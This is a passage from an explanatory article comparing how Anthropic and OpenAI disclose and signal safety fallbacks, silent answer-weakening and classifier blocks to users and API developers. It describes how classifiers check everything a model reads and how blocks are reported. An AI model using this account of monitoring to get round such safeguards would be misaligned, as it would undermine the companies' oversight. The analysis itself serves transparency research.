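Silent weakening also makes results harder to reproduce. Anthropic kept adjusting its classifiers after the launch, so the same request could get Fable's full answer one week and a weakened one the next. Visible fallbacks also change over time, but a researcher can record which model answered each request and exclude or repeat the affected ones.

### General disclosure and notice at each event

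OpenAI and Anthropic publicly explained all of these measures to some extent, but at first only Fable's visible safeguards came with a notice to the affected user:

| Case | Public disclosure | Notice to the affected user at first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | A blog post about acute distress, then Turley's wider statement | None, unless the user asked |
| Codex, February 2026 | A sentence in the launch post | None in the case on Hacker News, except in the logs |
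| Claude Fable 5, frontier development | A paragraph in the system card | None |
| Claude Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology | The launch post and the system card | A message at every fallback |

General disclosure is valuable. Critics could attack Anthropic's hidden safeguard on launch day only because the company had disclosed the safeguard, its methods and its estimated reach. If Anthropic had said nothing, the safeguard might have run for months. Disclosure also lets customers choose another product before they rely on this one.

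But a user cannot tell from it whether a particular answer is affected. A chip designer who read page 13 would have had reason to doubt every answer Fable gave about chips, including the good ones. A notice on each affected answer removes that doubt about all the others, if users can trust it to appear every time.

### How the companies signalled fallbacks in late 2026

By October 2026, Anthropic's apps showed a notice whenever a flagged request moved from Fable to an Opus model, and labelled the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stayed on Opus until the user switched back. Users could also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then paused the conversation, and the user could edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Neither setting let users override the classifier.

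The notice is especially useful because a file or search result can trigger the fallback even if the user's own message is harmless. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads. Similar arrangements have spread to less capable models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also pass some risky requests to a weaker model or block them.

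OpenAI moved towards delaying or withholding answers. Its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, from the summer of 2026, describes extra checks in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. An answer that passes arrives late, and the product may not show one that fails. An earlier version of the page included the wording of a message offering to retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. The message lets the user decide whether to accept that model, which the Codex subscriber in February could not do.

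Both companies' APIs report a block by default. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its API still returns a "cyber_policy" error, which can arrive partway through an answer. Anthropic's API switches models only if the developer asks it to, and it records the switch in the response. When it blocks a request, it gives a reason for stopping but returns status code 200, which web software uses for success. A program that checks only the status code could therefore treat a refusal as a normal answer and fail to notify its users.
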